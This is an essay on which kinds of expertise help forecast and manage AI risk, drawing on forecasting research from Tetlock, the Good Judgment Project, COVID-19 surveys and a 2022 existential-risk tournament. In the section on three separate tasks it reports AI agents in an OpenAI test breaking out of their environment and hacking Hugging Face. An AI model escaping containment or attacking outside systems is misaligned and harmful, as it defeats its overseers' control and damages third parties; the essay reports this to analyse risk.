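# What Expertise Is Needed to Forecast and Manage AI Risk

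## What would make someone an expert on AI risk?

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence will cause harm, combined with how severe that harm would be. It ranges from accidents and deliberate misuse to catastrophe and human extinction. AI researchers, technology executives, forecasters, biologists, computer security specialists and safety engineers can all claim some authority on the subject, but they disagree about how large the risk is and whose opinion should count.

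Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI research, had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry. When a New York Times podcast host raised Hinton's estimate in September 2026, Huang replied that it was "not grounded on science", as Scribner reported in *Enough predictions* (2026). Huang said of "doomers", the people who expect AI to end in disaster, "Their track record is horrible." Hinton had already conceded part of Huang's point in August, when he told CNN that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess" because there isn't enough evidence to calculate a precise probability.

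*'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) covers Hinton's reply, which came in October. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. That is a sensible way to treat a 10% risk, but it does not establish that the risk from AI is 10%. A transport authority can divide bus crashes by journeys to get a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar past cases, but nobody can do that for AI catastrophes.

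Huang's own forecast has the same gap. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that, days before the podcast appeared, he told CBS there was a "0% chance" of 2030 being the end of the world. His main argument was that AI safety is an engineering problem. That may be a reason to give a low number, but a forecast of zero needs much stronger support. Hinton has been open about how unsure he is. In an interview that Fortune reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he said the chance of AI taking control was very likely above 1% and below 99%, a range he thought nearly all experts would accept, and gave 10% to 20% as his own guess. Huang also sells chips to the industry he is defending, and he suspects the AI leaders who issue warnings of having "ulterior reasons". Motives are a good reason to check what someone says, but they don't show that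 it is false.

Why should anyone believe either man, then? The answer depends on what he claims to know.

### Three separate tasks

A single probability of AI catastrophe combines three kinds of judgement. The first is a forecast of AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems will be able to do and when. The second is a forecast of the harm that would follow from those capabilities. The third concerns management, where the forecaster has to guess how well other people will prevent or limit the harm.

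A 2026 incident shows how much these kinds of expertise differ. OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. The agents broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Dina recounts in *'Don't ship the product'* (2026). Predicting whether agents could carry out such an attack required knowledge of AI, but predicting how much damage they could do once inside largely required knowledge of Hugging Face's defences. Containing them required skill in building secure test environments, which someone could lack even if they had predicted the agents' abilities perfectly. The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026), an essay on a software engineering blog, attributes the escape to a "pedestrian failure of containment".

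For any one route to catastrophe, the arithmetic looks like this:

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(dangerous event, given the capability) × P(safeguards fail, given the event)

Take some invented values. If AI has a 50% chance of gaining the capability, a 20% chance of then starting a dangerous chain of events, and the safeguards have a 10% chance of failing, the result is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. Someone who agrees about the first two figures but expects the safeguards to fail half the time gets 5%. These two people have the same view of AI and differ fivefold about the danger, and more knowledge of AI might do little to bring them together. (A total would have to cover every route, including those that nobody has thought of, which is a large part of the difficulty.)

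### Five candidate qualifications

Hinton's claim to authority is based on technical knowledge of how researchers build and train AI systems and how those systems fail. This knowledge is most directly relevant to AI capabilities.

Another kind of expertise is knowledge of a harm pathway, the chain of steps by which an AI capability would lead to damage in the world. The people who know these steps may be virologists, nuclear weapons specialists or network defenders. *Fool's Expertise* argues for treating this knowledge as a qualification in its own right. It says that catastrophes result from long chains of causes that cross several fields, so a person can understand one link thoroughly without understanding the chain. For the same reason, the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, sends a team drawn from many specialities to a crash. The essay also points to a study of extinction risk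 by the research organisation RAND, whose staff spoke to eleven colleagues: six on biotechnology, two on nuclear weapons, two on risk analysis and one on climate change. The researchers deliberately left out AI experts because they wanted to avoid predicting how AI would develop. Instead, they asked what an AI would have to be able to do to cause each disaster.

RAND's approach divides the work cleanly and shows the limits of pathway knowledge. It identifies the abilities an AI would need, but someone else has to judge whether AI will have them. Pathway specialists also know best the routes that people have already used or studied, which helps less if the worry is an AI that finds a new one.

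Forecasting skill is the ability to turn scattered evidence into accurate probabilities on any subject. The best-known people with this skill are superforecasters, whom researchers identified by their unusually accurate scored forecasts, usually on geopolitics and economics. Business experience is Huang's main credential. Executives commit large sums on incomplete information and run organisations that have to deliver working products, and both sound relevant to managing a technology. Safety management is experience in keeping dangerous operations safe. It includes system safety, the engineering discipline of finding and controlling hazards across a whole system, including its people and organisation.

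A person can have several of these at once, but none of them implies another. An outsider can't tell from a title such as "AI pioneer" or "chief executive" which ones a person has.

### How to score a forecast

Huang's complaint was about track record, which can settle the question only if it means a full list of someone's past predictions, including the failures, each precise enough to score. Huang cites Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists, which was wrong. But one prediction is not a track record, whether an opponent chose it because it failed or an admirer chose it because it succeeded.

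Forecasts first need to be precise, because a judge can only score one that specifies an event and a date. Scribner applies Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate to societal collapse, Constantin applies it to AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades, and Fortune applies it to AI taking control. dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a report of a public discussion, says he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. The reporters may have introduced some of this variation, but a society can collapse without humanity dying out, so no one could score the forecast without first choosing a version. Huang's statement about 2030 at least has a date.

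Once a forecast is precise enough, the usual measure is the Brier score. Take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the result, and average over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Someone who said 100% would score 1 if the event didn't happen.

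Calibration is a different property, meaning that a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen. If she is calibrated, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance will happen. Suppose four people each forecast twenty events, of which ten happen.

| Forecaster | What they said | What happened | Brier score | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% for all twenty | 10 of the 20 | 0.25 | Yes |
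| Ben | 70% for ten, 30% for the rest | 7 of the ten, 3 of the rest | 0.21 | Yes |
| Cara | 100% for ten, 0% for the rest | 7 of the ten, 3 of the rest | 0.30 | No |
| Dan | 90% for ten, 10% for the rest | 9 of the ten, 1 of the rest | 0.09 | Yes |

Ana's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone tell which events are more likely than others. Ben and Cara are equally good at separating likely events from unlikely ones, but Cara is so overconfident that she scores worse than Ana. Dan knows more than the other three and doesn't overstate how much he knows. Someone who heard only one forecast each from Cara and Dan couldn't tell which of them was the better forecaster.

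### When experience produces good judgement

Most people who speak about AI risk have no such scores and ask to be trusted because of their experience. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists from opposing schools, worked out when that trust is reasonable in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of only one course of action under pressure and usually needed no other. Kahneman had started out assessing officer candidates for the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how each would turn out, but the training school's results showed his assessments had almost no predictive value.

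Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. They concluded that experience produces reliable intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, which are signs that reliably accompany what happens next. The person must also have a proper chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. For example, burning buildings show signs before they collapse, and fire commanders see many fires. Nurses in intensive care for newborns learn to spot an infection before the blood test comes back. In contrast, Kahneman and Klein judged that picking individual stocks and forecasting political events far ahead offer almost no valid cues to learn. An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Skilled poker players lose plenty of hands but still do better than weaker players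 over many hands.

In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler also require accurate feedback, and they add that experts must show superior performance that they can repeat.

Two other findings from Kahneman and Klein are relevant to the disagreement between Hinton and Huang. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can't tell from how a hunch feels whether it comes from skill. Expertise is also "fractionated", meaning that people can be skilled at some tasks in their field but not others. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be poor at spotting fraud, and a financial analyst who can judge a firm's prospects may have no skill at telling whether its shares are underpriced. Such experts and their listeners seldom recognize where the expertise ends.

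The two conditions test intuition, so they would not count against a forecast derived from data. They do apply to Hinton's figure, because according to dig.watch he has said that such numbers "are all just gut feelings".

### Where the feedback runs out

Short-term forecasts of AI capabilities come closest to meeting the conditions for expertise. Companies release new models often and testers publish the results, so a forecaster who expected a model to pass a certain test soon finds out whether it did. But someone who predicts what AI will do in 2045 must wait nineteen years for the first result. Researchers who train models get fast feedback on their experiments, which helps them practice predicting experiments. Only scored forecasts can show whether that skill carries over to predicting the field.

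Specialists can learn more from experience about some harms than others. Online fraud and computer break-ins are common, so a security specialist sees many cases and learns how at least some of them ended. An epidemic started with AI's help would not provide a similar series of cases to learn from.

Managing AI risk also combines tasks that give quick feedback with tasks that rarely do. A safety team can attack its own test environment every week and see at once whether the barrier holds. Huang, who says that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification, has long experience of that kind of checking. People learn much more slowly from rare accidents. In most years, a company that drops an expensive safeguard will report no disaster, just like a company that keeps it, and will have saved money. Large one-off decisions pose the same problem for executives generally. *Expertise*, a teaching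 text on business decisions, asks how many chances a manager is likely to get in a whole career to learn from a merger with clear feedback.

Catastrophe is the hardest case because forecasters get no repeated feedback. Suppose Huang and Hinton had forecast the same event by the same date, Huang at 0% and Hinton at 10%. If it doesn't happen, Huang scores 0 and Hinton 0.01, so Huang wins. If it does happen, Huang scores 1 and Hinton 0.81, so Hinton wins, but there may be nobody left to calculate the scores. If the true chance was 10%, Huang would still win nine times in ten. Hinton would have the better average over many such worlds, at 0.09 against 0.10, but we can observe only one. The fact that AI has not destroyed humanity so far is therefore little evidence of which of them has the better judgement.

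Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A warning about AI could instead prevent the harm it predicts. If it frightens companies into adding safeguards and the safeguards work, the person who gave the warning will seem to have been wrong.

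A formula cannot replace intuition here either. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which statistical rules beat human judges in 63 and lost in only 8, largely because rules use weak evidence consistently. Building such a rule requires a collection of similar past cases and an outcome to measure, and neither exists for AI catastrophe.

The risk could still be large, but Hinton's decades in AI research and Huang's decades at Nvidia give neither man special authority on this number. We still need to look for evidence on the separate steps. In *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compares AI risk with nuclear war. He says estimates that a nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions have serious grounding because they draw on Hiroshima, Nagasaki, later weapons tests and counts of warheads, whereas he regards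 the claims about AI as "mere speculation". Those data help much less with estimating how likely a nuclear war is. Still, nobody has ever observed a full nuclear war, and analysts were able to estimate the deaths by measuring its parts. The Hugging Face break-in provides a similar measurement of one early step for AI, because it showed that agents can get out of a badly contained test and attack an outside company. Nobody has yet measured the steps that would lead from there to a catastrophe.

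## What makes people good forecasters in general: subject knowledge or habits of thought?

Kahneman and Klein doubted that experience alone could teach anyone to forecast distant political events. They had evidence from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who had spent two decades scoring the predictions of people who forecast such events for a living. Arguments about whether experts can predict usually start with his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

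### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock recruited 284 experts, including government officials, professors and journalists, many of whom regularly gave advice or comment on political and economic trends. They made roughly 28,000 predictions between 1984 and 2003, according to PanAm Post's *Why Experts Almost Always Get It Wrong* (2019). Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground at the next election, keeping its position or strengthening it. The expert divided ten points among the three according to how likely each seemed. The benchmark for chance was an equal split, which someone who knew nothing could give.

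The average expert did only slightly better than chance and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same, as Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* recounts. More elaborate statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, the forecasters with the biggest media profiles tended to be less accurate than their lower-profile colleagues.

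Tetlock also had experts forecast outside their own speciality, and called them dilettantes in that role. The specialists had hardly any advantage over them. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, Collins says that subject expertise translates into confidence more than into accuracy. But the dilettantes were educated professionals who followed the news, so the study was comparing deep knowledge with moderate knowledge. The novices, Berkeley undergraduates working from short briefings, did worse than both groups. This suggests that learning about a subject helps a forecaster a good deal at first and much less later.

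The experts who forecast well differed from those who forecast badly in how they thought. Tetlock borrowed two labels from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing, such as a theory of how economies or empires work, and apply it everywhere. Foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and combine evidence that may conflict. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones (in the earlier example, Ben had it and Ana did not). Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts within their own field.

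That last result is odd because the people with the most relevant knowledge did worst where they should have had an advantage. The investment research site CXO Advisory takes two explanations from the book: rigid views do more damage the further ahead someone projects them, and hedgehogs become less flexible as they learn more. A specialist with a favourite theory can use each extra fact to explain away the evidence against it. Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs among both specialists and dilettantes, but even the most foxlike forecasters did much worse than formal statistical models.

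However, Tetlock could not assign people to think like foxes, so his data can't show that this way of thinking causes better forecasts. He also had no group of people already known to forecast well. His next project at least partly closed both gaps.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament between five university-based teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which won by a wide margin. The teams forecast, for example, whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012 or whether North Korea would test a nuclear device within a given three-month period.

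*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years of the tournament, which covered 199 questions. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests, but they did not have to be specialists in any subject. In the first year, 1,593 of them gave probabilities, and another 653 traded in prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen.

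The researchers then ran experiments inside the tournament. They randomly assigned some people to a short course in probability and others to none, and had some work alone and others in teams. Random assignment rules out the possibility that better forecasters chose the better conditions.

After the first year, the researchers took the five best performers from each of twelve experimental conditions and put these 60 "superforecasters", roughly the top 2%, in five elite teams of twelve. The table shows how the groups did in the second year. It uses a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so scores on yes-or-no questions are double what they would be on the earlier table's scale, and always answering 50% scores 0.5.

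| Second-year group | Forecasts in first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week after a question opened, superforecasters were about as accurate as untrained individuals were in its last week, when much more relevant news was available. People chose which questions to answer, so some of the gap might reflect easier questions, but the superforecasters also won by a wide margin after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

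*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters, who were selected for their high scores, stayed accurate for two years in a row across hundreds of questions. If they had been selected because of luck, their scores should have drifted back towards the average in the second year. Their consistency is good evidence of skill, but the researchers had also given them a title, excellent teammates and a reason to work very hard, so it is unclear whether they would have stayed at the top without this special treatment.

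Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, offer a cleaner test because they excluded the elite teams. They studied 743 forecasters who had taken part in both years. After the first 25 questions closed, they selected the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters and followed both groups through the remaining questions. The gap between the groups stayed above half a standard deviation for the rest of the two years. Forecasters had attempted only about 15 questions each by the time they were selected, so a fairly short track record helped predict later performance.

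### Which traits went with accuracy

The same 743 people had taken tests of reasoning, open-mindedness and political knowledge. Mellers and colleagues correlated the results with forecasting accuracy, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Reasoning ability and political knowledge each had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy. Actively open-minded thinking, which means weighing evidence without favouring one's own prior view, had a correlation of 0.10.

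These correlations are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in forecasting accuracy that a trait accounts for, which is about 5% for reasoning ability and about 1% for open-mindedness. The correlations would probably be stronger in the general population, because a trait can't explain much when almost everyone has a lot of it, and the volunteers scored about as well as MIT students on a short test of whether people can override a tempting wrong answer.

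The study supports the habits-of-thought view less than its reputation suggests. The researchers asked people to place themselves on the scale from fox to hedgehog, and the answers had no significant relation to accuracy. This doesn't refute Tetlock's earlier finding, because a single question about oneself is a crude measure and hedgehogs may not recognize their own style of thinking. But it does mean that an employer or a minister cannot identify good forecasters by asking people whether they are foxes.

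Knowledge, on the other hand, predicted forecasting accuracy as well as intelligence did. The knowledge test had true-or-false questions on current affairs, such as whether Armenia and Azerbaijan had formally settled their border dispute. It measured the broad, up-to-date knowledge of a serious newspaper reader, so a professor of Caucasian history could do poorly on most of it. Mellers and colleagues give an example of how such knowledge helps. A forecaster who read in 2011 that most of the UN General Assembly favoured recognising a Palestinian state might have expected recognition within weeks. Someone who knew the institution would have known that its members have many ways to delay a vote.

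Practice seemed to narrow the differences between forecasters. The correlation between accuracy and scores on a standard test of pattern recognition was 0.22 on the first 50 questions but only 0.10 on the last 50. So some of what looks like talent early on may be an advantage that other people can make up with practice.

### Updating, training and teamwork

Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts on each question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. Mellers and colleagues found that failure to update forecasts caused some of the worst errors. People who said they were 100% sure in the first fifth of the period a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, and many of them never returned to the question. People who said they were 100% sure in the last fifth were right about 90% of the time.

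Frequent updating helps partly because later forecasts draw on more news. That can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters were already far ahead in the first week. Frequent updating may also be a sign of general effort. The researcher Gavin Leech summarised David Manheim's sceptical account of superforecasting as ["intelligence + open-mindedness + giving a damn"]. The data fit that description reasonably well, and it isn't much of a criticism, since most experts who comment on the future don't return to the same question eight times.

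The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to begin with a base rate, average several estimates when they had them, extend existing trends and watch for common errors such as overconfidence. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed its effects through all four years of the tournament and found that it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the untrained group. A forecaster who would have scored 0.30 would score about 0.27 or 0.28. This improvement is small, but substantial for less than an hour of training. In the table above, however, the trained teams did no better than the untrained ones in the first and last weeks.

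Teamwork had a larger effect than training (their correlations with accuracy were 0.30 and 0.17). Team members shared news articles and criticised one another's reasoning, after some instruction in how to do that constructively. The researchers had assigned people to teams and training at random, so they could conclude that both improved accuracy, but they could not conclude the same about intelligence or knowledge.

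The project also shows that good habits improve average accuracy over many questions but can still lead to a large error on any one of them. On 1 September 2011 forecasters had to predict whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. As the training recommends, the best of them started near the base rate for a four-month period, about 20%, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

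The questions had another limit, which matters more for AI. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most concerned events between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. The project therefore provides little evidence about how well people can forecast 2045, or whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

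### Did superforecasters beat the experts?

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) concludes, after reexamining the evidence, that it doesn't support the stronger, widely known claim that the Good Judgment Project's amateurs beat professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30%. The figure became public in 2013 through a Washington Post column by David Ignatius.

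The main study, by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues, covered 139 questions from the tournament's third year. The analysts had traded in an internal prediction market, and the market price served as their collective forecast. The researchers compared it with forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm, which took people's latest probabilities, gave more weight to people with better records and more expertise, and pushed the combined figure closer to 0% or 100%. The two sets of forecasts therefore differed both in who made them and in how individual views were combined.

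In the same study, the project's volunteers also traded in a prediction market, and they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. If the volunteers had simply been better forecasters, their market should have beaten the analysts' market, so much of their advantage seems to have come from the algorithm. The algorithm also pooled superforecasters with ordinary volunteers, so the study never tested superforecasters on their own.

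Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two senior staff members at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, largely accepted this. They put the algorithm's advantage at 34.7% but agreed that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts. As indirect evidence, they added that in the fourth year the superforecasters had their own market, which did about as well as the algorithm. If that had also been true a year earlier, the superforecasters would have comfortably beaten the analysts' market. The inference is reasonable, but it compares different years and different questions, and the people making it sell superforecasts.

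Incentives cause a similar problem. Leech and Yagudin found that in several other studies the experts had goals besides accuracy, or were too few to produce a good combined forecast. An analyst whose superiors would blame them for missing an attack has a reason to overstate the chance of one, which would lower their accuracy score even if their judgement was good. One commenter on the review pointed out that the analysts may have been forecasting outside their specialties. A specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from work.

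Leech and Yagudin searched the literature and found surprisingly few fair comparisons between forecasters and experts. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The only study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts was unpublished, and in it the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. Leech and Yagudin remained almost certain that good forecasters beat the general public, and nearly as sure that they beat simple statistical models, but neither belief implies that good forecasters beat specialists.

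### Where specialists did better than the public

Outside politics, specialists have a better record. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to predict the results of an experiment in which people did a tedious task under 15 arrangements, some paying by the amount of work done and others relying on psychological motives. The average of the experts' forecasts came close to the results and was more accurate than the forecasts of 96% of the individual experts.

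As a group, the academics predicted better than non-experts did. But when DellaVigna and Pope scored only how well people ranked the 15 arrangements, the academics did no better. Non-experts could apparently guess which incentives would work better than others, and the academics added a sense of how large the effects would be, which is the sort of thing people learn by reading a lot of experiments.

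Knowing that someone was an academic in a relevant field helped predict their accuracy. Among these academics, however, accuracy did not correlate with academic rank, number of citations, field or experience with this type of experiment.

COVID-19 was a harder test, because the experts had to forecast something new to them. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey that asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public where the pandemic would stand at the end of the year. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, but included 19 epidemiologists and one virologist. The study compared the experts with the whole public sample and with the quarter of it that scored highest on a numeracy test.

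| Question (to end of 2020) | Outcome | Experts' median | Numerate public's median | Whole public's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

(The last three outcomes are themselves estimates, because nobody counted every infection.)

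The experts did better on every question, but by very different margins. On deaths, a number that was in the news every day, they were only a little closer than numerate laypeople, and every group's median was less than half the true figure. On infections, the experts' median was five times that of the numerate public, probably because the experts knew official counts were missing most cases, especially mild ones. Someone who took the official count at face value would guess far too few infections and therefore far too high a death rate, as the public did. Numerate laypeople still made this error because they didn't know about the missing cases.

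Each person also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The experts' ranges contained it 36% to 57% of the time, depending on the question, compared with 10% to 27% for the numerate public. So the experts were overconfident, but much less so than the numerate public. That would be surprising if expertise mainly inflated confidence, which is one way to read Tetlock's work.

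Other pandemic studies had broadly similar results. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* found in a British survey from March 2020 that healthcare workers forecast better than other people but still greatly underestimated the pandemic. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews studies from Germany, Poland and the UK that compared people's short-term COVID-19 forecasts with those of mathematical models. People did better on case numbers and the models did better on deaths, even when only self-declared experts were included. The people in those studies had chosen to forecast an epidemic repeatedly, so the non-experts among them probably knew far more than the public that Recchia and colleagues surveyed.

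Social scientists did less well at forecasting social change. In 2023 the Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of researchers, reported on tournaments in which teams of social scientists predicted monthly trends in the United States, such as changes in life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, up to a year ahead. Although the teams had the historical data, on average they were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that next month will match the past average, or the combined forecasts of about 800 members of the public. Teams did better if they included someone who had studied the specific topic, and also if they relied on past data and kept their models simple. Both subject knowledge and good habits therefore helped, and general training in social science did not make up for the lack of either.

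### Luu's futurists

All of these forecasts looked at most a few years ahead. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, the software engineer Dan Luu examined longer-range forecasts by grading the well-known futurists listed on Wikipedia whose predictions were old enough and clear enough to judge. Patrick Dixon, a business author, did best with 10% correct. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86%, but Luu based his figure on the same list they cite.

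For contrast, Luu looked at people with strong technical knowledge of what they were predicting. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon, got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right. Luu also judged that internal memos by Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders in the 1990s described the future of the internet very accurately, although they were too vague about dates to score. He attributes these successes to deep knowledge of the subject and a habit of studying their own past mistakes.

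Luu's account of Kurzweil's errors shows how subject knowledge can help. Kurzweil predicted that progress in computer chips would keep accelerating, based on a curve of past improvement that could not show when the trend would change. Semiconductor engineers at the time expected the opposite, because they knew which physical effects had been making chips faster and could see that some were about to run out. Luu says that even undergraduate courses covered the problem.

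The evidence is weaker than the contrast in scores suggests. Luu graded everything himself and chose the successful predictors from memory, already believing they were good. He discloses this and notes the bias it could cause. Yegge was mostly looking five to ten years ahead, while some of the futurists looked much further. Scoring by the percentage of correct predictions also rewards caution. For example, the economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, mainly by betting against rash claims. The blog Cold Takes reached a more favorable view on an overlapping question when it graded science fiction writers such as Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, and it acknowledges that there is no clear benchmark for a good score.

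Two of Luu's own cases also complicate his explanation. Kaku is an accomplished physicist who interviewed more than 150 scientists for his book, yet he had the lowest score of the three. His expertise was in quantum physics, and he seems to have applied it to computing, where he expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020. Steve Ballmer had information as good as Gates's when he ran Microsoft, yet he said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win significant market share. Luu also recalls that after he joined Google, trends that had looked mysterious from outside became fairly obvious. Some of what he calls deep knowledge may just have been access to a company's private data.

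### When subject knowledge helps

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the questions required different kinds of knowledge. Subject knowledge helped most when the answer depended on a mechanism or quantity that outsiders didn't know, such as the number of uncounted infections, the typical size of an incentive's effect, or the physics of a chip. It helped least when the useful facts were already in the newspapers and the rest was close to chance, as with many of Tetlock's questions about governments and coups. In those cases, a specialist and a well-read outsider had much the same evidence, and the outsider had fewer theories to defend.

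Asking a specialist to name the fact or mechanism behind a forecast will usually show whether their subject knowledge is helping. An epidemiologist in April 2020 could have said that official figures were missing most infections, and cited blood tests or the cases found by screening whole groups of people. A non-specialist could then have used that fact too. A specialist who can offer only a general theory and many years in the field is closer to Tetlock's hedgehogs, especially if the forecast is for the distant future.

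Even specialists who know the mechanism need the habits that Mellers and her colleagues measured. The COVID-19 experts understood the disease better than the public but still gave ranges that were much too narrow. Their ordinary work would not have corrected this, because few statisticians or clinicians ever have their predictions scored, whereas the Good Judgment Project's volunteers received a score every time a question closed. Learning to forecast also takes much less time than getting a scientific education, so it is easier to teach a virologist about base rates than to train a superforecaster in virology.

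Leech and Yagudin suspected that knowing how the technology works matters a lot when forecasting machine learning, the field behind modern AI. They argued that predicting what a larger model will be able to do requires some understanding of how abilities change as models grow. They therefore suggested recruiting competent machine learning researchers who were keen on forecasting, instead of relying on generalists. But they gave that idea only 40% confidence, because in 2022 they had almost no scored forecasts about AI to check it against.

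## Who has forecast AI progress most accurately?

Leech and Yagudin had so little evidence in 2022 because few people had made AI forecasts precise enough to score, and most of those forecasts had not yet resolved. Some have resolved since. In the one tournament that compared them, specialists predicted AI models' test results somewhat more accurately than superforecasters did, but both groups expected much slower progress than AI companies went on to make. Far fewer forecasts of AI's practical effects have been scored, and in the best-known case the experts overestimated the effect.

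### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Over four stages, they forecast first alone and later in teams. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that made others more accurate. Because the two groups could read each other's reasoning, the tournament doesn't show how either would have done without the other.

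By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers, though its best-known forecasts, those of human extinction, cannot be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

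Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Such rules had an advantage because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. Asking many people would therefore have improved accuracy more than choosing the more accurate group.

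The AI questions went differently. The table shows how likely each group had thought the results that AI systems reached.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
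| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The first three rows are best read as the chance forecasters gave of AI scoring at least as high as it did. If a forecaster's ranges are sound, about half of the results should fall in the upper half. All three fell in the upper half of the experts' ranges and in roughly the top fifth of the superforecasters', which suggests that both groups underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters more so. This is weaker evidence than three independent misses would be, because the same kind of language model was used for all three tests, so anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have missed on all of them.

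The olympiad is a plain yes-or-no event, so the Brier score from earlier applies directly. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, which makes the outcome 1:

Experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

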